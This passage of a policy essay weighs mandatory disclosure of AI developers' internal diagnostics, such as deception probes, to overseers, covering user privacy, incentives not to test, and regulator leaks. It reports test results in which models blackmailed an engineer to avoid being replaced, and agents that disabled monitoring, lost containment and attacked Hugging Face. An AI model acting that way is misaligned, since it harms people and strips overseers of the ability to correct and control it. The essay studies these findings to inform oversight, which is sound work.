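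Stein also reviewed Wang's rulings only for error, rather than deciding the question afresh. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", which is the test for overturning such an order. Another judge could reasonably strike a different balance. In 2021 a judge in the same district told the parties in a case about a weight-loss app to use search terms, because the plaintiffs had no need to see the other users' chats.

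De-identification is the weakest of the three safeguards. OpenAI noted in its filing that AOL published the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, and that two New York Times reporters identified one of them. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticises the court for trusting anonymisation too much.

But removing more text can make the evidence useless. Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called OpenAI's over-redaction of the logs "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*).

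The dispute over the sample continued in July, when the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden its ability to search for their articles and had destroyed millions of chat histories. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*, written for the Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that the sanctions could stop OpenAI from using the 20 million chats in its own defence. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

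An overseer who accepts a company's keyword search has to trust the company to search properly. METR could spot the gap in OpenAI's transcripts only because it had the message board to compare them with. An overseer who lets the developer filter conversations should at least get a random sample of the conversations that were filtered out.

### What each safeguard costs the overseer

Regulators can have stricter duties of secrecy than a newspaper's lawyers. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU law, explains that data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, and that their staff must keep it secret even after leaving the job. EU law therefore limits the privacy risk while still giving regulators access. Leaks remain possible, but they would expose fewer conversations if the overseer held fewer.

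Sampling is the simplest way to reduce the number of conversations the overseer reads. It could read all 200 flagged replies and a random 500 of the other 9,800, leaving 9,300 private. If it found no lies among the 500, it could be 95% confident that the probe had missed fewer than 60. To lower that limit to about ten, it would have to read around 2,500. Finding rare events takes large samples, which helps explain why the publishers asked for so many logs. A sample of 20,000 conversations would have contained, on average, at most about one relevant conversation, and could easily have contained none.

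With aggregation, the developer sends only totals, such as 200 flags in 10,000 replies. Nobody outside the company reads anything private, but the overseer can't check whether the flags are right or test the false-alarm rate, which is needed to estimate how often the system lies. Detailed totals can also identify people. If a table shows one flagged conversation about a rare disease in a small town, the neighbours may know whose it was. The developer could leave out groups below a minimum size, such as ten people, but this would hide the rare events a safety overseer cares about.

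Synthetic prompts, which the overseer or the developer writes, need not contain any user's data. The overseer can share them freely and run them again on the next model. However, a model may notice that it is in a test, and a probe that works on invented lies may fail on real ones. The developer could report the flag rate on real conversations alongside the rate on synthetic ones. If the probe flagged 2% of real conversations but only 0.1% of synthetic ones, the overseer would know that the synthetic prompts were missing something.

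De-identification lets the overseer review real conversations, but the names, dates and numbers it removes are often needed to tell whether a reply is true. If a model gives the wrong dose of a drug and the developer has removed the number, no reader can spot the mistake. If the developer deletes a patient's name from the transcript but hands over activations that the model computed from the original text, someone could still recover the name from the activations. To prevent this, the developer would have to run the model again on the edited text, and the probe might then give a different score.

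A use limit restricts what an overseer may do with disclosed information. It could, for example, stop a safety regulator from searching conversations for tax fraud or passing them to the police. It leaves the data intact, so the overseer can check the model almost as well as it could without the limit, although staff may have to ignore evidence of other wrongdoing. However, a court might order the overseer to hand over its copy for some other purpose, unless the law also prevents that. Deleting the data early reduces this risk, but then nobody can re-examine it when a later finding casts doubt on the first one.

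For most purposes, the best arrangement is probably for the developer to report the totals and for the overseer to read the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest on the developer's premises, with a limit on how it can use what it reads. The overseer should need a specific reason to request activations from customers' conversations, such as a plan to test a new probe, and synthetic prompts may be good enough for such a test.

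### Could an AI system have a claim to privacy?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a far more ambitious diagnostic, which he calls thought logging. It would record what an AI system believes, wants and intends over time. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system with "kill" and "humans" active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Existing methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, only partly reveal these attitudes.

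A thought log would be a privacy problem for users too. It would include the system's beliefs about the person it was talking to, and some of these might be guesses about things the person never typed.

Chalmers then asks whether logging could wrong the AI system itself. Logging a human in this way without consent would violate the person's privacy. But few people think current AI systems have privacy rights, since on the standard view they aren't conscious and don't matter morally for their own sake. Future systems might be conscious and able to reflect rationally, and Chalmers thinks they could then have rights similar to ours. People would still have to weigh violating a system's privacy against benefits such as preventing harm to humans. Chalmers says the right balance would be hard to find, and he doesn't propose one.

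In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and treating those systems well, and that it deserves more study. The safety measures they discuss include surveillance, constraint, deception and alteration, which would all raise ethical questions if people used them on humans or animals.

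These arguments usually start from consciousness or the ability to suffer. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system could have moral status without either. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. An AI system could in principle have both capacities without feeling anything. They don't think today's systems have these capacities, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately. They also think such a system's claims would differ a lot from a human's, so its claim to privacy might differ from ours.

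A sceptic can reply that an AI system has no thoughts to keep private. The philosopher John Searle argued decades ago that manipulating symbols by rule never amounts to understanding, however good the answers are. If he was right, improving a language model brings it no closer to having private thoughts, and a thought log is just a technical record.

Chalmers says that researchers can log a system's goals and representations without deciding whether it has a mind, since even a thermostat has a goal in this minimal sense. That is a good defence of thought logging, but it doesn't help the case for the system's privacy. Nobody owes a thermostat privacy, so having a goal in this sense can't be enough to create a right to it.

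Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument is harder for the sceptic to answer, because it doesn't require a system to feel anything. The sceptic would have to show that no machine could have a real sense of justice, or that having one isn't enough for moral status. But the dispute makes little difference for the models that a disclosure law would cover now, because Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't count them as persons either.

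### Limiting what developers measure, or what they share

If a future system did have a claim to privacy, the claim could restrict what the developer measures or with whom it shares the results. A strict limit on measuring would stop the developer from running its deception probe, so neither the developer nor an overseer could learn from the probe that the system was lying.

Such a limit would also block research into whether the system deserved that protection. Chalmers suggests that researchers could examine a system's internals to help determine whether it has real beliefs and desires. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want research on how close AI systems are to having the two capacities in Rawls's definition. Without internal measurements, researchers would have to rely mostly on the system's behaviour and its written statements about itself, which depend heavily on the setting.

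A limit on sharing would let the developer run the probe but restrict who could see the result. This would do little to protect the system, because the developer has the most power over it and would still know the result. If Anthropic's emotion probes one day gave good evidence that a model was suffering, the company could cite the model's privacy as a reason to tell nobody, even though an outside overseer might be the only one able to make the company change anything. If the law ever protects an AI system's privacy, it should restrict publication well before it restricts disclosure to overseers.

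For users, by contrast, the new risk comes from sharing their conversations, which the developer already has. Limiting who sees those conversations, and for what purpose, therefore protects users.

An overseer might also want to run new probes, which would intrude on the system further than sharing existing results would. A future law could require a safety or welfare reason for each new measurement. Asking for the system's consent would be a weak safeguard, because a developer could train it to agree. Limiting the disclosure duty to measurements the developer has already made would avoid this problem.

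## Stigma, and the incentive not to test

If a duty to disclose covers only existing measurements, a developer can escape it by measuring less. It may be tempted to, because a bad result can cause stigma, which is a greater loss of trust than the evidence warrants. For example, a developer suffers stigma when customers leave because they mistook a probe's false alarms for lies. Customers leaving because a model really does deceive people is an intended result of disclosure.

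### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had attempted blackmail in a test. The company had told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional firm and given it emails showing that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the new system shared its values.

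Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it tended to choose ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. BBC News ran the story under the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The article explained that the firm was fictional, but anyone who saw only the headline could have thought Claude had blackmailed a real person.

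A month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers adapted it for o3, which then blackmailed in 9% of runs.

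These results help to separate stigma from deserved distrust. Readers in May would have been right to conclude that leading models would sometimes blackmail people in contrived situations, but wrong to conclude that Claude was unusually dangerous, because most of its main competitors did much the same. Anthropic briefly appeared to be the only company with this problem because no other company had published a blackmail test.

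The 2025 percentages in both findings are a poor guide to current models, and could be too high or too low. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. That is an improvement, but the scenario had become famous by then, so the later models may have recognised the test. Later models have also misbehaved in other ways. Mythos Preview broke rules while its activations showed signs of concealment, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

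Anthropic also kept publishing unflattering results after the bad press, including in the Mythos Preview card 11 months later. But Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety research, so its example doesn't show that other companies would do the same.

### Could published findings make later models worse?

Publication might also teach later models to misbehave. Language models learn from web text, which now includes many articles about AI systems that blackmail and deceive, and a model trained on them might learn that AI systems behave this way. Anthropic came to believe something like this about Opus 4, and traced its blackmail to web text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

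Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a controlled test of the idea. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first model got ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out text about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, with a blocklist that cut 9.3% of the main dataset. The other two got the ordinary data plus millions of AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice. The system chose badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

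The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions that offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as making a successor loyal to itself while hiding this from evaluators. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the researchers had written the extra documents to match them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
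|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The third row matters most for disclosure. Billions of tokens about misbehaving AI raised the rate by six percentage points on questions that matched the documents and had no effect on the others. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the six points may be chance. The second row shows a larger effect, but the blocklist removed science fiction and neutral discussion as well as safety findings, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from removing the findings.

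Tice and colleagues also put all four models through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still selected the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. But they found lasting harm when they added such documents in other ways, so developers can't rely on post-training to undo the effect.

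The experiments also added a lot of text. The third model read about 5 billion extra tokens in the main stage of training, equivalent to more than 30,000 long system cards at 150,000 tokens each. Press coverage multiplies the text about a single finding, but leading developers train on far more data than these experiments used. The models were small, and a choice between two answers is a crude measure of how a capable agent would act.

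This is a weak argument against disclosure to overseers, because they can keep a report off the web. It is a slightly stronger argument against publication, though a developer can remove its own safety reports from its training data. Publishing an account of how a developer found and fixed a problem might also do more good than publishing nothing, since in many of the documents that helped, the AI system considered the harmful action and rejected it.

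### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Economists have studied a more serious problem, the incentive not to test, since the 1980s. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why sellers might disclose the quality of their products without a law requiring it. The seller of the best product benefits from proving its quality. Buyers then assume that anyone who stays silent is selling something worse, so the seller of the second-best product discloses too, and so on until only the seller of the worst stays silent.

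This argument assumes that sellers already know how good their products are. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, drops that assumption. A seller that has to run a test to learn its product's quality may decide not to run it if a rule would force it to disclose the result.

Suppose a sound product is worth 100 and a flawed one 40. Each is equally likely, and a test that tells them apart costs 10. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests and finds its product sound announces the result and gets 100. A firm that finds a flaw stays silent and gets 40, because buyers assume a silent firm's product is flawed. Testing therefore brings in 70 on average, or 60 after the cost of the test. A firm that doesn't test has nothing to announce and gets 40, so every firm tests.

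This works even if buyers are less suspicious. If they pay *s* for a product whose maker is silent, a maker who tests earns (100 + *s*)/2 − 10 on average, which is more than *s* whenever *s* is below 80. Buyers would never pay more than 70 for an unknown product, so testing always raises the maker's expected earnings.

Now suppose the law makes every firm that tests disclose the result. A firm that stays silent must not have tested, so its product is worth the average of 70. Testing still earns 60, so nobody tests. Firms would skip even a test that cost 1, because testing would then earn 69, which is still less than 70.

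In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell weigh two effects of mandatory disclosure. It lets people make better use of what firms know, but it may also lead firms to learn less about their products' risks, because they can't hide bad results. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society, depending on which effect is larger.

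California's SB 53 creates a little of this incentive, since a large developer that never assesses the catastrophic risk from internal use has no summary to send the state. The developer must also publish a safety framework, which makes it harder to skip assessments altogether but leaves it a lot of choice about how thorough they are.

### Assumptions that fail for AI developers

The example assumes that the test is perfectly accurate, and that a firm can withhold its result but can't fake it. Outsiders are assumed to know that every firm could test and what a test costs, but to be unable to discover the flaw themselves. The example also assumes that a firm can't test in secret under the duty, and that the result is useful only for selling the product.

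NTIA found that outsiders often can't tell whether a company is withholding a result or has none. They therefore don't treat silence as a sign of bad results, although the case for voluntary disclosure requires them to. If a developer loses little by staying silent, it can test, publish the good results and withhold the bad ones. Voluntary disclosure would then produce plenty of testing, but overseers would rarely see the results they most need.

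The assumption about selling is the least realistic. Developers run diagnostics mainly to find and fix a model's flaws. Suppose a firm can repair the flaw for 20, after which its product is worth the full 100. If it tests, it ends up with 100 half the time and 80 the other half, after paying for the repair. That averages 90, or 80 after subtracting the test's cost of 10. The firm would get only 70 by not testing, so it does better to test even with a duty to disclose.

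Stigma can remove the incentive to test. If buyers who hear about the original flaw will pay only 70 for the repaired product, the firm ends up with 50 when it finds a flaw. Its average after testing falls to 65, so it is better off not testing. In this example, the firm stops testing if buyers discount a fully repaired product by more than 20.

The simplest answer is to require the test as well as the disclosure. A firm that skips the test saves 10, so a fine of more than 10 would make testing worthwhile if every offender were caught. If the regulator catches only one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 50. Legislators can fairly easily require a deception test before a model's first internal use, but they can't specify every experiment a researcher might try, and the most valuable diagnostics may come from those experiments. A developer could also satisfy the law with a weak probe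 that never flags anything.

So the model is a good argument against a disclosure duty that applies only to developers who test, but a much weaker one against disclosing tests that the law requires or that developers can't do without. The danger that disclosure will discourage testing is greatest for optional research that might uncover something embarrassing and wouldn't help the developer finish its next AI system.

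### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute with California gives some idea of how self-reporting can hurt a company. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safe its testing was. No court has ruled on the claims.

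By then OpenAI had disclosed a good deal. It announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and, Reuters reports, promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Within days it revealed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

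Bonta's suit uses some of these disclosures against the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two examples. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

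In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this was more than the company had told the public. OpenAI had disclosed this number, the most damaging one, privately to an overseer, and the state made it public in the complaint regardless of the company's wishes.

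In a statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI had reported these cases itself, and that nobody had confirmed 80 cyberattacks. A reader can't tell from the total whether the other cases were nearly as serious or mostly involved agents opening a forbidden web page. Some of the resulting distrust may be stigma. But losing control of agents more than 80 times is bad on almost any reading, and OpenAI could reduce the stigma by publishing what happened each time.

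The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has handed over. Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September, asking about cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about.

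OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to share information. He also told the Associated Press that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit seems to target OpenAI alone for a problem "every major AI lab" has found. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But that doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

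The direct penalties might be small. IBTimes UK reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations each by the OpenAI Foundation and the company, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who relied on them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it develops and tests its models, which could cost far more.

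Another developer's lawyers might conclude that OpenAI would have been better off not counting its failures. A company with poor monitoring would have had fewer incidents to admit and no total for a prosecutor to quote. This deterrent effect is an inference from the incentives, and no developer is known to have cut back its testing because of the suit.

The effect may also be modest. OpenAI says it learned of the breach from Hugging Face, so it could not have kept the attack secret by measuring less. Reuters reports that AI companies have admitted some breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. California is also suing over the monitoring itself, alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. A developer that stopped monitoring could face the same charge.

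The suit probably discourages developers from volunteering totals to a prosecutor more than it discourages them from testing. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry and that attorneys general in 15 states have requested information from OpenAI. A developer that answers one authority candidly has to assume that the others may use the answer.

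### Common tests and limits on use

If every developer had to run the same tests and report at the same time, none would look worse than the others just for having tested its models. Under such a rule, the public would have learned on the same day in 2025 that Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 had all resorted to blackmail in tests. Developers would also find it harder to choose easy tests. But a common test set would not reduce distrust that all the models deserved, and developers as a group might dislike that.

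Internal diagnostics are difficult to standardise. A probe trained on one model's activations won't work on another's, so an overseer can't give every company the same probe. Instead, it could give them all the same labelled conversations and ask each to report how many lies its own probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. The experience with o3 shows that even a written scenario may need changes before a particular model understands it.

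Tests also become less reliable once they are widely known, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and models may learn to recognise them. The experiment by Tice and colleagues shows that documents written to match a set of questions can easily change a model's answers, although the improvement carried over to other questions. An overseer would have to keep some of the tests secret and replace them regularly. No common test would have caught the message boards that OpenAI's agents invented, because nobody had thought to look for them. Common tests can set a minimum standard, but developers still need a reason to investigate surprises.

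Use limits are meant to give developers a reason to test. The law could bar regulators from basing a penalty on a developer's own report, much as aviation regulators limit penalties for pilots who report their mistakes. But that limit alone wouldn't restore testing in the economists' example. Firms there skip the test because buyers would pay less if it revealed a flaw, and buyers would still see the flaw.

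Confidentiality restores the incentive to test. Suppose a firm that tests must show the result to an overseer, who keeps it secret, but the firm may still publish good results. Buyers then take silence as a sign of a flaw, as they do when disclosure is voluntary, so testing earns 60 and not testing earns 40. Firms test again, and the overseer also learns about the flaws.

A penalty can still discourage testing. If the overseer makes a firm with a flaw pay *F*, testing earns 60 − *F*/2, and firms stop testing once *F* exceeds 40. If buyers assume instead that a silent firm ran no test, not testing earns 70 and testing earns 75 − *F*/2, so firms stop testing once *F* exceeds 10. AI customers are probably more like the buyers in the second case, since silence about safety tests is common and most people don't notice it. A use limit is therefore most valuable when combined with confidentiality.

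It is hard to decide what the limit should cover. If it protected everything a developer had reported, the developer could make evidence of serious wrongdoing unusable by reporting it first. A narrower rule would stop the state from quoting OpenAI's count of 80 to justify a penalty, but leave it free to sue over the Hugging Face attack with evidence from the victim or from OpenAI's logs. The limit should also lapse if a developer lies or leaves out known incidents, because overseers would otherwise give up a penalty in exchange for a false or incomplete report. And the limit should never stop an overseer from ordering a developer to fix a dangerous model. The expense of a fix might discourage some testing, but an overseer who couldn't order one would have little use for the information.

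## How disclosed measurements could be misused

Limits on how an overseer may use a developer's measurements can't stop a hacker from copying the overseer's files or an evaluator from taking a training method to a rival. Opponents of disclosure argue that each new holder of the measurements creates another opportunity for theft or leaks. The harm a thief or leaker could do depends on what they want and on whether the developer has disclosed a conclusion, a number, raw data or the measuring tool.

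### What different people could do with a disclosure

Disclosed measurements could show attackers where a system is weak. A conclusion such as "our safeguards are adequate" doesn't help them, but naming the weakest safeguard or listing each safeguard's failure rate shows them where to start. Raw data are more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts of a developer's internal tests may contain hazardous information, including details of weaknesses in its safeguards. Access to the diagnostic tool itself could be more dangerous still, because someone who ran a misuse detector in private could learn what it misses without alerting anyone.

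The deception probe in the opening example is meant to detect lies by the model rather than misuse by customers, so a criminal would gain little from its 200 flags. A stolen copy of the probe would also be almost useless without the model, since it needs the model's activations. The greater danger comes from the access that evaluators need to run such tools. Charnock and colleagues consider a malicious evaluator who uses a version of the model without its safety training to help with a cyberattack. Bag searches wouldn't prevent this, but monitoring what evaluators ask the model might.

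Rivals mostly want to know how the developer trained the model, and one flag rate would hardly help them. A series of rates from successive checkpoints could help if it came with notes on what the developer had changed, because a rival could learn which changes worked without paying for the experiments. With raw data, a rival could train its own model on thousands of replies and the reasoning behind them. The tool carries the most risk here too. According to Charnock and colleagues, word probabilities can reveal facts about a network's size and design, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the network. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers reduces this risk.

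Evaluators who assess several companies may also pass on know-how without meaning to. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion is having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. That would discourage copying, but it would also make engineers less likely to tell the evaluators about a problem.

A foreign state may want to know both a model's weaknesses and how it was trained, and it has the resources to collect small pieces of information and combine them. If a developer told a regulator only that an unreleased model could carry out a serious cyberattack, another government that saw the report would learn how far the developer had got. It would learn more from test scores, and the raw data or the diagnostic tool might help it catch up.

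States can also break into government offices. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that Chinese state-sponsored hackers got into the US Treasury's network through an outside supplier.

Governments may be wary of giving even their allies early access to AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies not to share their new models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, until American authorities had tested them. The companies had not confirmed this when ITPro published its article. If the report is right, the US government treats early access to a model as something to control for national reasons, as well as a way to check safety.

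Officials in the developer's own country can often misuse a conclusion or a number alone, because they want a reason to act rather than a copy of the model. If a diagnostic measured a model's political leanings during training, an official could use an unwelcome score to press the company to change what the model tells voters about the government, or to justify giving a public contract to a friendlier firm. Raw data could expose users to investigations unrelated to safety, and access to the diagnostic tool would let the official run political tests that the developer had never thought of.

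California's publication of OpenAI's count of 80 incidents isn't a clear case of such misuse, because the state was suing over safety.

Encryption does not stop officials with authorized access from misusing the measurements. Secrecy can make this misuse easier, because outsiders can't object to something they don't know about. A law could require the regulator to record its reason for requesting each measurement. It could also require the regulator to publish the number of requests and their stated purposes every year, which would not give a thief any useful information.

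### Do regulators leak?

The closest parallel to a government store of AI diagnostics may be the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), because US law made companies use it to describe their own weaknesses. It belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran an anti-terrorism programme for chemical plants. High-risk plants had to submit security plans describing their fences, locks and alarms, as well as vulnerability assessments, which could include the location of their security features. CSAT also held personal details of people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks.

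In January 2024 an intruder broke into a network device that served CSAT and used it several times over two days. CISA (2024) told the plants that the intruder might have reached the assessments, the security plans and the personal details, although its investigators found no sign that anyone had got beyond the device or taken data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

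The assessments were therefore at risk but, as far as CISA knows, nobody stole them. The agency still handled them poorly in some ways. Some submissions dated back to 2007, and the programme that required them had expired in July 2023, as Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* notes. CISA wrote to the plants almost five months after the intrusion. By then the press had known about it for three months, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

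CISA took the system offline when it found the intruder, and later offered 18 months of identity protection to people vetted since December 2015. It had to ask the plants to contact them because it had never had authority to collect their addresses. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* describes these steps but mentions no change in how long the agency keeps vulnerability assessments, although deleting old ones would have left less for another intruder to find.

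The 2016 intrusion into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), exposed earnings that companies had not yet announced. The SEC (2019) alleges that a Ukrainian hacker took test files, which companies could send in advance to check that EDGAR would process their real filings. Some of these files contained the unannounced earnings, which traders allegedly exploited ahead of at least 157 announcements, making at least $4.1 million. Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019) puts the number of stolen files in the thousands. Companies did not have to put real earnings in test files, but when they did, the SEC had to keep them confidential.

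The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 and quickly fixed the flaw, but did not discover the possible trading until August 2017, according to the ABA Journal. In *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, SEC chairman Clayton (2019) conceded, "No system can be entirely safe from a cyber intrusion."

The SEC then made the data it held less sensitive. In 2018 it stopped asking for social security numbers and dates of birth on certain forms. Investment funds would also have had to report their holdings within 30 days of the end of each month, but the SEC's *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-PORT* (2019) lets them file all three months' reports up to 60 days after the quarter ends. A fund's January holdings would therefore reach the SEC by 30 May instead of 2 March, when they would be less useful to a thief. The fund must still record its January figures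 by 2 March, and the SEC can ask for them.

In 2024 the SEC adopted amendments that would have made the monthly holdings public. It delayed the amendments the following year, and in February 2026 it proposed returning to quarterly publication, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

An AI regulator could copy the SEC's arrangement by having developers keep their probe results ready for inspection and send only a summary. If it also copies the delay, it should make an exception for urgent results. A model can change a great deal in three months, and the engineers in the opening example were already using theirs.

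A more recent breach shows how a leak can damage oversight itself. Hackers spied on more than 100 email accounts at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, for over a year. The OCC (2025) confirmed that the hackers had gained access to supervisory information from banks. Banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own cyber vulnerabilities, but Robertson and colleagues found that the regulator had not said whether the hacked emails contained any. Many banks learned of the breach from the press, according to S&P Global.

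Robertson and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by pausing electronic sharing with the OCC. Citigroup, which was under tighter supervision because of a consent order, did not pause sharing. OCC examiners could still read information at the banks' offices during the pause.

These three cases show that regulators can lose control of sensitive information, and that they may take months to notice or to tell the companies concerned. They can't show how often this happens, because years without a breach go unreported. Developers can also lose their own secrets, so disclosure should be judged by the risk that each extra copy adds. Suppose each office that held a copy had a 1% chance of a breach each year, independent of the others. With one office the annual risk would be 1%, but with 50 the chance of at least one breach would be about 40%. This is a good reason to limit the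 number of copies, but it does much less to justify refusing disclosure to a single overseer.

There appears to be no public record of a developer's confidential AI safety information leaking from a regulator or outside auditor. Britain's AI Security Institute had a security incident in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing targeted real people online, but ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) mentions no loss of developers' data. The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring, because few overseers have held detailed diagnostics, and most of those have held them only briefly. A breach like the one at the OCC could also go unnoticed for a year.

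### Trade secrets that bear on risk

A developer can argue that a single leak destroys a trade secret. A court can punish whoever leaked a training method, but it can't make rivals forget it, and some of those rivals may be in countries where the court has no power. Developers stand to lose a lot, since some are seeking valuations of over a trillion dollars. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want much deeper outside scrutiny, but even they accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

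But the facts a developer most wants to hide can be the ones an overseer needs to judge the risk. Suppose the next version of the model in the opening example gets 20 flags instead of 200 because the developer has invented a new way of rewarding honest answers. Rivals would want to know how it works. An overseer would need to know too, because the new flag count would be unreliable if the reward was based on the probe's own score. If the law let developers withhold trade secrets from overseers, this company could report the lower count without disclosing how the reward worked.

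The objection is therefore much stronger against publishing measurements than against disclosing them to an overseer. An overseer can learn about the new reward without telling a rival. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers, product-testing laboratories and potential acquirers. An acquirer may well be a competitor, so companies evidently accept some risk to their secrets when they expect to profit. However, they can choose a buyer and walk away from talks, and they couldn't do either with a regulator. A compulsory system would therefore need to protect secrets at least as well as a contract with a buyer does.

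Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The second idea needs caution because METR's AI readers made mistakes that people took time to notice, and an auditor who never saw the originals couldn't correct similar mistakes.

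The developer shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as a secret, as it largely is under California's redaction rule. An overseer who saw the unredacted report could agree to protect the reward method but insist that the developer publish an embarrassing flag rate, since that rate wouldn't help anyone build a model.

### Four tiers for one probe

A law could deal with much of this by giving different people different amounts of the same diagnostic. Adding the measuring tool to Charnock and colleagues' three grades of information about a developer's own tests gives the following arrangement for the deception probe, which the developer has run on 10,000 replies from its unreleased model:

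| Tier | What the developer provides | Recipient | What the recipient can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
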